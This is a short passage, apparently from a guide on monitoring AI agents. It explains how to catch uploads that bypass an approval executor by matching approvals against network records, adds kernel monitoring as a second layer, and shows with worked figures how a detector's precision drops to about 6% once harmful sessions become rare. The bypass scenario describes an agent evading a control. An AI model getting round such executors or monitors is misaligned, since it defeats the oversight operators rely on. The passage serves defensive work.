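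Bypasses are easier to detect than bad intentions. If every deployment should pass through the executor, the security team can compare the executor's approvals with the network records. An upload to the cloud service without a matching approval means something bypassed the executor or the records are incomplete, and either is worth investigating. Errico recommends monitoring in the operating-system kernel as a second layer for this reason, though kernel monitoring can't enforce AARM's context-dependent rules by itself.

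If the limits work well, harmful sessions become rarer, so a larger share of a general detector's alerts will be false. In the earlier example with 10 harmful sessions among 10,000 a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gave a precision of 40%. If new limits prevent nine of those ten harmful sessions, the detector still raises about ten false alarms a day but finds only two real cases every three days, and its precision falls to about 6%. The company is much safer, but its analysts may start to ignore the alerts. It could avoid some of the false alarms by running the detector only on sessions in which the agent used a powerful permission, such as making payments.
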